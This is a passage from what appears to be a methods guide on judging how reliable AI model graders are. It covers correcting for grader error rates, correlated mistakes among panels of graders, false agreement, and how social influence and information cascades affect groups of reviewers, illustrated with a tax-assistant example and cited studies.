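The two methods agree here but differ in precision. The next table gives the standard error, or typical sampling error, of each method in percentage points when the assistant's true accuracy is 67% and people label 300 answers chosen at random from a very large batch. It also gives the standard error for the human labels alone, without the grader.

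| Method | Grader passes 95% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones | Grader passes 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| Error-rate correction | 4.4 | 2.2 |

Correcting for the lenient grader's error rates gives a less precise estimate than using no grader at all. Lee and colleagues show how accurate a grader must be for its corrected scores to improve on human labels alone. None of the graders they measured on Chatbot Arena, a benchmark built from people's votes between pairs of model answers, was accurate enough, though the stronger ones came closer.

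The error-rate correction works better when the share of right answers changes but the grader's two error rates stay the same. Suppose the team improves the assistant to 80% accuracy. The grader now passes 86% of its answers, and the team can use the old error rates to recover the correct figure, (86 − 50) / 45 = 80%. Subtracting last month's 13.3 points would give 72.7%, so prediction-powered inference needs fresh labels. The team can also pool old labels to estimate the grader's error rates. Five months of labels, 1,500 in all, would cut the lenient grader's standard error from 4.4 points to about 1.9, lower than prediction-powered inference achieves with 300 new labels.

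But a correction loop tends to change the grader's error rates. Take the 300 answers again, and suppose the assistant properly repairs the 50 wrong answers that the grader flagged and changes nothing else. The grader passed the 50 remaining errors before and will probably pass them again. It would then pass 290 of the 300 answers, or 96.7%, and correcting that figure with the old rates gives an impossible accuracy of 104%. The true accuracy is 83%, which a fresh sample of human labels would reveal. So the error-rate correction suits comparisons between versions that make similar mistakes, but a team that has been revising against the grader's verdicts should collect new human labels.

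### Leniency in model graders

Some published measurements show higher false pass rates than the 50% in the tax example. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, then had each model judge the feedback from all 14. Human experts checked the feedback from six of the models. Most models accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but typically flagged less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

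This leniency is hard to see in overall accuracy because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. A grader that passes 96% of valid comments but flags only 25% of invalid ones is still right about 91% of the time.

The strictest grader, Gemini 2.5 Pro, flagged 53.5% of the invalid feedback, but it also passed the smallest share of the valid feedback, 83.8%. Whether it was the best grader depends on what the loop does with a flag. False alarms only waste time if a person checks each flagged answer, but if the assistant automatically rewrites whatever the grader flags, some right answers will become wrong.

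Adding graders didn't fix the leniency, partly because they tended to miss the same errors. A majority vote of all 14 flagged only 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Jain and colleagues caught 30.9% by rejecting any comment that at least four graders flagged, and this rule still passed 95.5% of the valid feedback. Their best results came from estimating each grader's two rates from the human labels and correcting for them, much as in the tax example. The largest error in a model's estimated score was then 1.2 points, compared with 17.6 for the worst single grader. The method relies on each grader's rates staying the same whichever model it is judging.

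Some verdicts (9.7%) were missing, often because the grader had not followed the required format. Repairing most of these cut the majority vote's largest error from 14.8 points to 4.8. A team should therefore check how its software counts missing verdicts before concluding that a grader is strict or lenient.

The graders in this study date from 2025 or earlier, and they judged only one kind of task. Newer models may be stricter, and the same model may be stricter about tax than about Python. A team can check how strict a grader is on a given task by planting a hundred or so errors for it to find.

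### When experts disagree about the right answer

A known-answer test works only for questions that have a settled answer. The tax team can look up a threshold, but two good accountants may disagree about whether a client's home-office claim is "reasonable". For questions like that, the usual substitute is to measure how often the source agrees with experts. Readers can interpret that figure only if they also know how often the experts agree with one another.

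*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) presents a test of this kind for AI safety proposals. The task is to identify which of two research proposals experienced researchers prefer. Ten researchers scored 135 proposals written by a model, with four researchers scoring each proposal. They first worked alone, then discussed their scores in pairs and revised them. To measure agreement, Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the pair they had not spoken to, so that partners influencing each other couldn't inflate the result.

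The researchers agreed 53% of the time before discussion, barely more than chance, and 49% of the time afterwards. Agreement was 68% among judgments that a researcher still held with strong confidence after discussion. Discussion alone doesn't explain this higher figure, because overall agreement fell slightly. Agreement on strong-confidence judgments was 59% before discussion, but the increase to 68% could be chance, because there were only 65 comparisons after discussion.

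Recordings of the discussions help explain why the first round went so badly. In 17% of the disagreements, one of the researchers had misread the proposal, and in another 9%, one of them didn't know of relevant earlier work. The schedule may have contributed, since it allowed about six minutes for the first reading of each proposal and four for the discussion. Mistakes like these are worth removing before anyone treats the labels as an answer key. But more careful reading wouldn't settle the 23% of disagreements that came from different expectations about what would work, or the 21% that came from different views of what makes a proposal valuable.

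The final test has 92 pairs of proposals, limited to confident judgments in which one proposal scored at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers agree with these labels 77% of the time. The best model, Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the other models ranged from about 41% to levels that chance could explain.

The 77% is a rough estimate. Often no other researcher had scored both proposals in a pair, so the calculation combines scores from different people. Baig and colleagues report 83% agreement on the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both.

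Errors in the labels lower every score, even a perfect judge's. Suppose each pair of proposals has a right answer, all the researchers are equally accurate, and their errors are independent. If they agree 77% of the time, each is right about 87% of the time, since 0.87² + 0.13² is about 0.77. A perfect judge would then match the labels only 87% of the time, and the model's 60% agreement would correspond to an accuracy of about 64%. If the researchers follow the same fashions, however, they could agree often and still be wrong.

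The models also had faults that an ordinary team could look for in its own graders. Swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' stated preferences by up to 25 percentage points. Models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although they had been told not to focus on this. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions. Its overall score of 60% implies that it chose the proposal the researchers had rejected in about three quarters of the other 18 pairs.

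Baig and colleagues found that Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, despite being among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. Even Fable 5 scored only slightly above chance. With 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of roughly 10 points either way, so the test can't reliably rank models with similar scores. Still, the results give a team little reason to let any of these models choose between research proposals unsupervised.

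Models do much better when an experiment can settle the question. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research problems and measured how much computing they used to reach a given score. Each tested model chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate, fixed model wrote the code. The best model, Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human expert on each task, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37.

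These results are compatible with the low scores on TASTE. A model in Sherburn's test sees the outcome of each experiment and can change course, whereas TASTE scores a model's verdict on a plan against other people's opinions of the plan. A low score on TASTE may mean that the model judges proposals badly, or that its verdicts differ from those of ten researchers on questions that only the finished research could answer.

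## Measuring how often sources make the same mistakes

When several graders take the same known-answer test, the results also show which mistakes they share. The tax team can reuse its planted errors to check whether graders A, B and C miss the same ones. This comparison can also help resolve the uncertainty that the team marked with a dotted line for grader C on its source map.

### Error correlation and the effective number of sources

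The team gives every grader the same items and makes a table with a row for each item and a column for each grader. It enters 1 where a grader erred and 0 where it was right, then correlates the columns pair by pair. If two graders err on shares *p₁* and *p₂* of the items, and both err on a share *b*, their error correlation is

r = (b − p₁p₂) / √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two sources made errors independently, they would both be wrong on a share p₁p₂ of the answers, so *r* is zero when the actual overlap is no larger than that. The two reviewers in the earlier example each missed 180 of 900 wrong answers, and they had 108 misses in common. Their error rates are both 0.2 and their overlap is 0.12, so r = (0.12 − 0.04) / 0.16 = 0.5.

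Wrong answers and right answers need separate tables. Suppose two graders each miss half of the wrong answers and flag 5% of the right ones, and their errors are independent within each group. Pooling 100 wrong answers with 900 right ones would produce a correlation of 0.21 between the graders' errors, only because both graders do worse on wrong answers.

The average correlation across all pairs gives the effective number of sources. For *k* sources, it is

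n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)r).

The formula comes from survey sampling. Averaging *k* independent errors of equal variance divides the variance by *k*, while averaging correlated ones divides it only by n_eff.

| Number of graders | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.67 | 1.33 | 1.11 |
| 3 | 2.14 | 1.50 | 1.15 |
| 4 | 2.50 | 1.60 | 1.18 |
| 10 | 3.57 | 1.82 | 1.22 |
| No limit | 5 | 2 | 1.25 |

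Three graders with r = 0.5 are worth 1.5 independent votes, and a fourth raises that to 1.6. The total can't exceed 1/r, which is 2, no matter how many graders the team adds.

A small test gives only a rough estimate of how correlated graders' mistakes are. If a test with 100 planted errors measures a correlation of 0.5, the true value could plausibly be anything from 0.3 to 0.7, so three graders could be worth between 1.3 and 1.9 independent votes.

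The team can compare its panel with simulated independent voters to find out how much dependence lowers the accuracy of a vote, which the effective number of sources doesn't measure. For each item, a program draws a random verdict for each grader, using that grader's measured error rates, and takes the majority. It repeats this thousands of times. The simulated accuracy minus the real panel's accuracy is the accuracy lost to the graders' shared errors.

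### Measurements on panels of model graders

Kohli followed this procedure with nine graders from seven model families, where a family is a group of related models from one developer. The graders read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their most common label served as the right answer.

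The average correlation between graders' errors was 0.391, which makes nine graders equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. A typical five of the nine were already equivalent to 1.96. The majority vote of all nine was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single grader and about 94% for simulated independent voters. All nine were wrong on 51 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

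Kohli found between 2.0 and 2.5 effective votes on two other sets of sentences and on a task of choosing the better of two model answers. Rewording the prompt made little difference. Asking the graders to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456.

People appeared more independent, with 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes on the three sets of sentences. But Kohli estimated this by drawing ten labels per item at random from the pool of human labels, which assumes that no two people are more alike than any other two. The answer key also came from the same people, so a mistake most of them made would count as the right answer. Both choices probably make the human panel look more independent than it was.

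A panel with a low effective number can still outperform its best member. *SynthAVE* (2026) describes 21 configurations of model graders that check labels for online shopping data. Their errors correlated at 0.36, so they were worth only about 2.6 independent votes, yet the panel outperformed every individual grader. Kohli's panel had a similar effective number but lost to its best member on the other three tasks, by 2.5 to 6.5 points.

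One reason is that pairwise correlations leave out how errors overlap among three or more sources. Here are two possible panels of three graders, each tested on 100 wrong answers.

| | Panel X | Panel Y |
|---|---|---|
| Missed by each grader | 20 | 20 |
| Missed by both members of any pair | 8 | 8 |
| Error correlation | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Effective number of sources | 2 | 2 |
| Missed by all three graders | 0 | 8 |
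| Missed by at least two graders | 24 | 8 |

Under a majority vote, panel X misses 24 of the 100 wrong answers, more than any one of its graders misses alone, while panel Y misses only 8. If the team instead rechecks every answer that any grader flags, panel X catches all 100 and panel Y still misses 8.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that pairwise correlations aren't enough to determine how often every source fails at once. When 67 language models attempted 330 mathematics problems, all of them failed on 17 (5.2%), so no vote could have selected a right answer to those problems. Statistical models fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted that all of them would fail on only about 2%.

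Question format also affected how often all the models failed together. Chen gave models 79 graduate-level science questions as multiple choice, and each question was answered correctly by at least one model. When the options were removed, all the models missed 10 of them. Multiple choice gives every model a chance of guessing correctly, so it may hide gaps that would appear when the assistant writes free text. The tax team should therefore use answers in the form its users see when it counts the items that all its graders miss.

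### Agreement on the same wrong answer

When questions have several wrong options, a team can also check how often two models that both err choose the same wrong option. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports this for over 350 models, mostly from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice results. On Stanford's Helm leaderboard, pairs of models chose the same wrong option on 60% of the questions that both got wrong. Random choices among three wrong options would match a third of the time. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, pairs matched on 42% of such questions, compared with 13% expected from random choices.

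This agreement rate differs from error correlation because it leaves out how often both models err on the same question. Two models could rarely err on the same question and still choose the same wrong option whenever they did.

When two models both answered incorrectly, they gave the same wrong answer more often if they came from the same developer. The difference was 2 points on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face, after controlling for accuracy and other features. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different developers. On Helm, agreement was about 5.5 points higher when one model's accuracy was one standard deviation higher, and the difference was larger if the other model was also accurate.

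Some pairs of models made suspiciously similar errors. When Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 99.87% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them. If graders A and C showed a similar result, the tax team would have good reason to treat them as one source, whatever their developers disclose.

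Kim and colleagues also tested how shared errors affect grading by using one model's answers as the key for marking the others. Each grader overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked an answer right whenever both had made the same mistake. This overstatement was greatest for models from the grader's own developer. Each grader also understated the accuracy of stronger models, because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had got wrong. A team that uses this method to compare an old assistant with a better new one may therefore underestimate the improvement.

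### Hard items and bad labels

Sources that share no evidence or training can still make the same mistakes because some items are hard. Suppose two graders check a set of wrong tax answers. Half contain obvious errors, which each grader misses 5% of the time, and half contain subtle errors, which each misses 35% of the time. Within each half, the graders err independently. Overall, each grader misses 20% of the wrong answers and both miss the same 6.25%, which gives a correlation of 0.14 between their misses.

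When graders make the same mistakes because they find the same items hard, the correlation weakens a vote just as much as copying would. But it needs a different fix, because replacing a grader won't help if the new one finds those items hard too.

In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities each write the same missile-launch program without communicating. The programs failed on the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) with 48 programs written by AI agents, varying the agent, the model and the programming language. Two or more programs failed on 429 of a million tests, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent.

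Ron and colleagues traced many of the joint failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Clearer wording might therefore reduce these failures more than bringing in a new programmer would. Voting still helped a great deal. A single program failed on 387 tests on average, while a majority vote of three programs failed on 131.

To see how much of the correlation between sources' mistakes comes from difficulty, a team can compare sources within groups of similarly hard items. Kohli sorted the sentence pairs into three groups by how much people had disagreed about them. Difficulty measured this way explained only 7% of the panel's shortfall against independent voters, or 13.5% with ten groups. Difficulty may also explain some of the rest, because sentences that people find easy could be hard for every model.

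Mistakes in the answer key are more misleading, because they make independent errors look correlated. Suppose two graders are each right on 95% of 1,000 items, with independent errors, and the key is wrong on 50. Both graders are right on about 45 of those 50 but are scored as wrong. The measured correlation between their errors is 0.45, so three such graders would appear to be worth 1.6 independent votes instead of 3.

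The same faulty key barely affects weaker graders. If each is right only 70% of the time, the measured correlation between their errors is 0.03, because their real errors far outnumber the correct answers that the key marks wrong. Bad labels can therefore make accurate graders look more alike than inaccurate ones, even if all their real errors are independent.

Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models tend to make the same mistakes, but mislabeled test questions could account for part of this pattern. Both leaderboards draw on a question set called MMLU, and *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) reports that reviewers flagged label errors in 374 of 5,984 MMLU questions (6.25%).

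Wrong reference answers are unlikely to account for most shared error. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, asked 15 models to estimate 529 quantities that nobody would know exactly. The models tended to miss the same quantities in the same direction. An audit flagged 5.5% of the reference answers as possibly wrong, but removing those items changed the models' average error per item by only about 5%.

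A team can guard against mistakes in the answer key with little effort by having a person recheck every item that all the graders apparently missed. There are usually few of these items, and they are likely to include any mistakes in the key.

### False agreement

The shared errors that do most harm to a correction loop are those in which two graders pass the same wrong answer. Neither raises an objection, so nothing prompts a revision. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, call this *false agreement*. Let *p₁* and *p₂* be the shares of wrong answers that the two graders pass, and *r* the correlation between those errors. Rearranging the formula for *r* gives

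false agreement = p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

The p₁p₂ part is the overlap that would occur by chance, and the rest comes from correlation.

Suppose one grader passes 10% of wrong answers and another passes 5%. If their errors are independent, both graders pass 0.5% of wrong answers. If their errors have a correlation of r = 0.3, both pass 0.5% + 0.3 × 6.5%, or about 2.5%. They can't both pass more than 5%, because the second grader passes only 5%. Out of 1,000 wrong answers, both graders could therefore pass about 5, 25 or 50 with no change in either grader's accuracy.

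With these error rates, the correlation is only 0.69 even when the overlap is complete. Two graders can have a correlation of 1 only if their error rates are equal. So a moderate correlation between a strong grader and a weak one may mean that the weak one catches almost nothing the strong one misses.

A low rate of false agreement doesn't show that a pair of graders is good, because a grader that flags every answer never joins another in accepting a wrong one. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models on true and false claims, and the models tended to answer "yes". Pairs of models jointly accepted 30.2% of the false claims. When the researchers raised the threshold for a "yes", so that each model accepted fewer true and false claims, false agreement fell to 13.3%. The tax team can fairly compare false agreement only between pairs that pass similar shares of right answers.

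### Estimating shared errors without an answer key

All the calculations so far require knowing which answers are wrong. Gorbett and colleagues developed a way to detect some shared errors without that knowledge, using pairs of statements of which exactly one is true. In their example, one statement is that 61 is less than 72, and the other is that 61 is greater than 72. A grader that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. If two graders each accept both statements, they must have accepted the same false one.

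The *consistency floor* is the share of pairs in which two graders both accept the true statement and the false one. False agreement, the share in which both accept the false statement, cannot be lower than this. Suppose two graders judge 100 pairs, and both accept the false statement in 10 of them. In 6 of those 10, they also both accept the true statement. False agreement is 10%, and the consistency floor is 6%.

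In the other 4 pairs, at least one grader accepted the false statement and rejected the true one. Those answers are wrong but consistent, so they look the same as correct ones. If both graders make this mistake on the same pair, the team sees two sources that agree and has no contradiction to investigate.

The verdicts give a minimum for false agreement but no useful maximum. If the graders agree on accepting a statement in 90 of the 100 pairs, the verdicts are consistent with a false agreement rate anywhere from 6% to 90%. Gorbett and colleagues prove that nobody can narrow this range without labels or further assumptions.

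The share of false agreement that the floor detects depends on the graders. With the models' own threshold for "yes", the floor detected 71% to 98% of false agreement, depending on the dataset, largely because the models accepted so many contradictory pairs. After the researchers corrected for that tendency, it detected 30% to 78%. A low floor is not evidence that graders are independent, because graders that have learned to avoid contradicting themselves could have a floor near zero and still share many errors.

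The tax team could pair "This client must file a return" with "This client does not have to file a return". It would have to check that the statements in each pair can't both be true. For example, "The client may claim actual costs" and "The client may claim the flat rate" could both be true, and a grader that accepted both would then have made no error.

A method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979 tries to estimate each source's error rates from agreement alone. It takes a provisional answer for each item, such as the majority verdict, and calculates how often each source departs from those answers. It then gives more weight to the sources that appear more accurate, revises the provisional answers and repeats the process until the estimates barely change.

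The method assumes that errors are independent once the truth is fixed. If they aren't, it can count a shared error as two correct verdicts. Suppose half the answers in a large batch are wrong, and graders A, B and C each correctly judge 80% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones. A and B have an error correlation of 0.5, while C errs independently. A and B will agree on 84% of the answers, and each will agree with C on 68%.

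Under the independence assumption, these figures fit accuracies of 91% for A and B and 72% for C. The method therefore overestimates the accuracy of the two graders that share errors and underestimates that of the only independent one. Because the fit is exact, the team couldn't detect the problem from the verdicts alone. The estimates also imply that A and B err together on at most 9% of the answers, but they actually do so on 12%.

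Gorbett and colleagues found the same kind of failure in real data. For claims about film reviews, 51 of 78 pairs of models had more false agreement than the Dawid–Skene estimates allowed. On the other three datasets, this happened in 9% to 37% of pairs. In Kohli's main test, the method was right 70.7% of the time, slightly less often than a simple majority vote, but it did slightly better than the majority on one of the other tasks.

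*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) gives overlapping training data, shared architectures and reused prompts as reasons why the assumption that errors are independent fits model graders poorly. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) shows that without this assumption, verdicts alone yield a range of possible error rates instead of a single estimate.

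A small number of labels is therefore enough for a useful estimate. If an accountant checks a random 200 of the answers that both graders passed and finds 12 wrong, then about 6% of all the answers both passed are wrong. This estimate requires no assumption about how the graders' errors are related, but it does assume the accountant is right.

### Mixing model families

Teams often choose graders from different developers, hoping they will make different mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 models from five families and found only a small benefit. They used *probes*, simple classifiers that judge a claim from a model's internal activity instead of its written answer. With one type of probe, the average error correlation was 0.36 between models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families, but false agreement was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across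 them. With another type, the correlation was 0.42 within families and 0.35 across them, while false agreement was slightly higher across families.

The formula for false agreement shows why such a fall in correlation helps so little. Suppose the team has a grader that passes 20% of wrong answers and wants to add a second grader.

| Second grader | Wrong answers it passes | Correlation with the existing grader | False agreement |
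|---|---|---|---|
| Same family | 20% | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| Another family | 20% | 0.26 | 8.2% |
| Another family, less accurate | 26% | 0.26 | 9.8% |
| Same family, more accurate | 15% | 0.36 | 8.1% |

Switching to a grader from a different family helps about as much as finding one from the same family that passes 15% of wrong answers instead of 20%. The benefit disappears if the grader from the different family passes 26% of wrong answers.

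A similar problem affected the comparison itself. Two of the five families had only one model each, so those models, which were less accurate than average, appeared only in cross-family pairs. When Gorbett and colleagues left them out, false agreement was still about a percentage point lower across families than within them with one type of probe, but no different with the other. The one-point difference was no longer distinguishable from chance when they compared only models of similar size. False agreement in individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a team learns far more by testing the two graders it plans to use than by checking who made them.

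Other studies disagree about how much model family matters. Among Kohli's nine graders, the average correlation was about 0.44 for pairs from the same family and 0.39 for pairs from different families. The three most correlated pairs each combined graders from different families. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60. Keeping only the best grader from each family reduced the panel from 2.18 effective votes to 1.93. *SynthAVE* found a wider gap, with correlations of 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. It also found that adding a grader from a new family helped more than adding a new prompt.

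Even a different kind of model may repeat the same errors. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, studied models that return a probability for each permitted verdict instead of writing text. They took the most confident errors of one such model, Jev, and checked how three ordinary language models had judged the same cases. In 96% of the verdicts, the language models gave Jev's wrong answer, compared with about 50% expected if the errors were independent. For a second model like Jev, the figures were 86.5% and 48%.

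Some of that overlap may come from the labels. The human raters disagreed with each other on most of the cases where Jev was confidently wrong. The raters may also have followed conventions missing from the models' instructions. Rao and Callison-Burch say their data cannot separate these explanations from habits the models share through training.

### Accuracy against diversity

Diversity helps most when the sources are about equally accurate. Chen formed all 455 possible panels of three from 15 models and compared each panel's majority vote with its best member. On a hard set of questions, the vote scored 10 points lower on average, because two weaker models could outvote a stronger one. Chen then took six models of similar accuracy and compared votes among different models with votes among repeated answers from the best one. With three answers per vote, the different models did better by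 an average of 2.7 points. On a set of mathematics problems where the models' errors were more correlated, the advantage was smaller and might have been chance.

Fortuna and Bertalanič found a similar pattern in numerical estimates. Combining thirty answers from the same model gave only 1.7% less error than a single answer, because the model missed each quantity in much the same way every time. Mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced error by 6.6% compared with teams that each used only one of those models. But none of the 4,928 mixtures did significantly better than a team using only the most accurate model. Among mixtures of five, a team's error depended almost entirely on how accurate its members were and hardly at all on how correlated their errors were. All 15 models were fairly small and had little room to reason, so stronger models could behave differently.

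Using different models also helped with writing code. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models solve 224 programming problems and combined the programs by majority vote. Votes among three or five programs improved results by less than half as much as they would have if the programs had failed independently, and by less than 30% as much when a single model wrote all the programs.

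These results apply to sources that vote or whose answers the team averages. A weaker grader can still help by flagging answers for a person to recheck, because in that role it can't outvote a better grader. Its value then depends on the share of the better grader's mistakes that it catches, which is 1 − (false agreement ÷ the better grader's error rate). For the pair with error rates of 10% and 5%, that share is 90% if their errors are independent and about half at r = 0.3. Among the probes that Gorbett and colleagues tested, it averaged around 40%.

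## Groups, social influence and echo chambers

In most of the panels measured so far, members judged alone, and their errors overlapped because of shared training, shared evidence or hard items. Reviewers who start out independent can also lose that independence when they see one another's verdicts.

### Information cascades

Suppose several reviewers sign off a tax answer in turn, on a form that shows the earlier signatures. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) shows that decisions made in such a sequence can stop adding information after the first few, even if everyone reasons perfectly. This happens in an *information cascade*, which begins when a person's best choice is to copy the earlier decisions regardless of their own evidence.

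In the simplest version of the model, the answer is equally likely to be right or wrong, and each reviewer's private check gives the correct verdict two times in three. The checks err independently. Reviewers see the earlier verdicts but not the checks behind them, and they toss a coin when the evidence is evenly balanced.

1. The first reviewer follows their own check and gives the correct verdict with probability 2/3.
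2. The second reviewer can work out what the first one's check showed. If the two checks agree, the second reviewer signs the same way, and if they disagree, the second reviewer tosses a coin. Both verdicts are therefore correct with probability 4/9 + 1/9 = 5/9, and both are wrong with probability 1/9 + 1/9 = 2/9. The reviewers split in the remaining 2/9 of cases.
3. Two matching verdicts are correct with odds of 5 to 2. A third reviewer whose own check disagrees has evidence of only 2 to 1 on the other side, which leaves odds of 5 to 4 in favour of copying. So the third reviewer copies, whatever the check shows. Everyone later in the line does the same, because a copied verdict tells them nothing new.
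4. If the first two reviewers split, their checks cancel out and the third reviewer starts afresh.

The line therefore settles on the wrong verdict in 2 cases out of 7, or 29%. A single reviewer alone would be wrong 33% of the time, so a line of a hundred reviewers is hardly better than one. If eleven of them had recorded their verdicts separately, the majority would have been wrong only 12% of the time. The chance that a cascade has started after four reviewers is 95%.

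More accurate reviewers reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. If each check is right 80% of the time, the line of reviewers settles on the wrong verdict in one case out of seven. Its accuracy is then 86%, lower than the 89.6% that three such reviewers would reach by voting independently.

Cascades are also fragile. A hundred matching signatures carry no more information than the first two, so the odds that the signers are right are still 5 to 2. If one new check that everybody can see points the other way, the odds fall to 5 to 4, and the next reviewer whose own check also disagrees will go against the earlier signers. By contrast, conformity that a group enforces by punishing dissenters tends to become more robust the longer it lasts.

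Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) explain in *Information Cascades and Social Learning* that if reviewers can see the earlier checks as well as the verdicts, the pool of evidence keeps growing and the line eventually settles on the right verdict. The eleventh reviewer would be right 88% of the time, the same as a majority vote of eleven. Their review also gives real examples of people following others too closely. Patients have refused good kidneys because patients ahead of them in the queue had refused them, and in a field experiment, professionals at the Chicago Board of Trade followed other people's mistaken choices over their own information.

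### Experiments on social influence

People who estimate a number can move part of the way towards one another, so influence doesn't have to erase their own information as it does in a cascade. The effect of influence on the group depends on which way the average moves. Suppose three reviewers estimate how many of last month's tax answers were wrong, and the true number is 100. In each round, they see the group's average and move halfway towards it.

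| | Estimates | Average | Squared error of the average | Average squared error of the individuals | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before sharing | 60, 80, 130 | 90 | 100 | 967 | 867 |
| After one round | 75, 85, 110 | 90 | 100 | 317 | 217 |
| After three rounds | 86, 89, 95 | 90 | 100 | 114 | 14 |

Sharing estimates removes most of the noise but none of the bias, so individuals become more accurate on average while the group's average stays as wrong as before. After three rounds, the true number lies outside the range of the estimates, so anyone who takes the narrow range as a sign of accuracy will be misled.

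In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) found that seeing other people's estimates made a group's estimates much more alike without significantly reducing the group's error. They asked 144 students in Zurich, in 12 groups of 12, six questions about Swiss geography and crime. The students estimated each answer five times and earned money for accuracy. Between rounds, they saw no information about the others' estimates for two of the questions, the group's average for another two, and everyone's estimates for the remaining two. Students who saw others' estimates became more confident, even though the true answer was about one place nearer the edge of their group's 12 ranked estimates.

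The group's error did fall slightly, because the students were shown averages inflated by a few huge guesses, which drew their low estimates up towards the truth. When they estimated the number of murders in Switzerland in 2006, for example, their median guess was 170, their average was 838 and the true number was 198. The improvement therefore had little to do with the students learning from one another.

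A larger experiment found a clearer benefit. In *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) placed 1,040 people in online networks of 40, while another 320 worked alone. Everyone estimated quantities such as the calories in a meal or the number of sweets in a jar, then had two chances to revise. In half of the networks, each person saw the average estimate of four neighbours. The other half had a star shape, in which one central person saw the average of the other 39, who saw only that person's estimate.

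The table gives the error of each group's average, in standard deviations of people's first estimates.

| Group | First estimates | Final estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Four neighbours each | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Star, central person's estimate on the side of the truth | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| Star, central person's estimate on the other side | 0.84 | 1.01 |

Error fell in 12 of the 13 networks in which everyone had four neighbours, probably because people with worse estimates revised them more, which moved the group towards its more accurate members. They revised more even after the researchers accounted for how far each person was from their neighbours' average. In the star networks, the result depended on which side of the group's average the central person was. Accuracy on one type of question barely predicted accuracy on another, so the researchers could not have solved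 this by putting a reliably accurate person at the centre.

These results are closer to those of Lorenz and colleagues than they first appear, because in both experiments agreement grew much faster than accuracy. In the networks where each person had four neighbours, the spread fell by 43%, from 0.96 to 0.55, while the error fell by only 11%. A smaller experiment could easily miss an improvement of that size.

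Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, tried to reconcile the conflicting findings by reanalysing four datasets, with 2,885 people in 99 groups and 54 estimation tasks. They found that the effect of influence depends on the combination of *centralization*, meaning how unequal people's influence is, and how the first estimates are distributed. Errors were smaller with equal influence when the first estimates followed a roughly bell-shaped curve, and with unequal influence when a few estimates were extremely high.

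A dominant member can improve a group's estimate. Suppose the right figure is 100, nine reviewers say 100, and one types 10,000 by mistake. Their average is 1,090. If one reviewer chosen at random gets a third of the influence and all ten, including that reviewer, share the rest equally, the group's estimate will improve to 760 nine times out of ten. But it will be 4,060 if the dominant reviewer is the one who made the mistake, and the expected error is the same as under equal influence. Almaatouq and colleagues note that the best structure can depend on how one measures error. Using the median is a simpler remedy here, because the median of the ten estimates is 100.

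The reanalysis treats the average of the first estimates as perfectly equal influence and assumes that discussion can only make influence less equal. This assumption is reasonable because some people talk more or are harder to persuade, but the reanalysis infers the inequality instead of measuring it in each conversation. Burton and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmically mediating communication to enhance collective decision making*, reached a compatible result in an online experiment by changing who could see whose estimates. Their algorithms could make groups more accurate without access to the right answers, but the effect again depended on the first estimates.

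Which estimates people see also affects how much a group's accuracy improves. In *Crowd control*, Jayles, Sire and Kurvers (2021) asked 216 students, in groups of 12, to estimate large quantities before and after seeing up to 11 of the other students' estimates. Because people tend to underestimate large quantities, the researchers sometimes showed estimates somewhat above the group's median, using earlier questions to judge how large the shortfall would be. This improved the group's accuracy more than showing random estimates or those nearest the median. However, the students' estimates moved closer together in every version of the experiment, so closer agreement alone was not evidence that the shared bias had shrunk.

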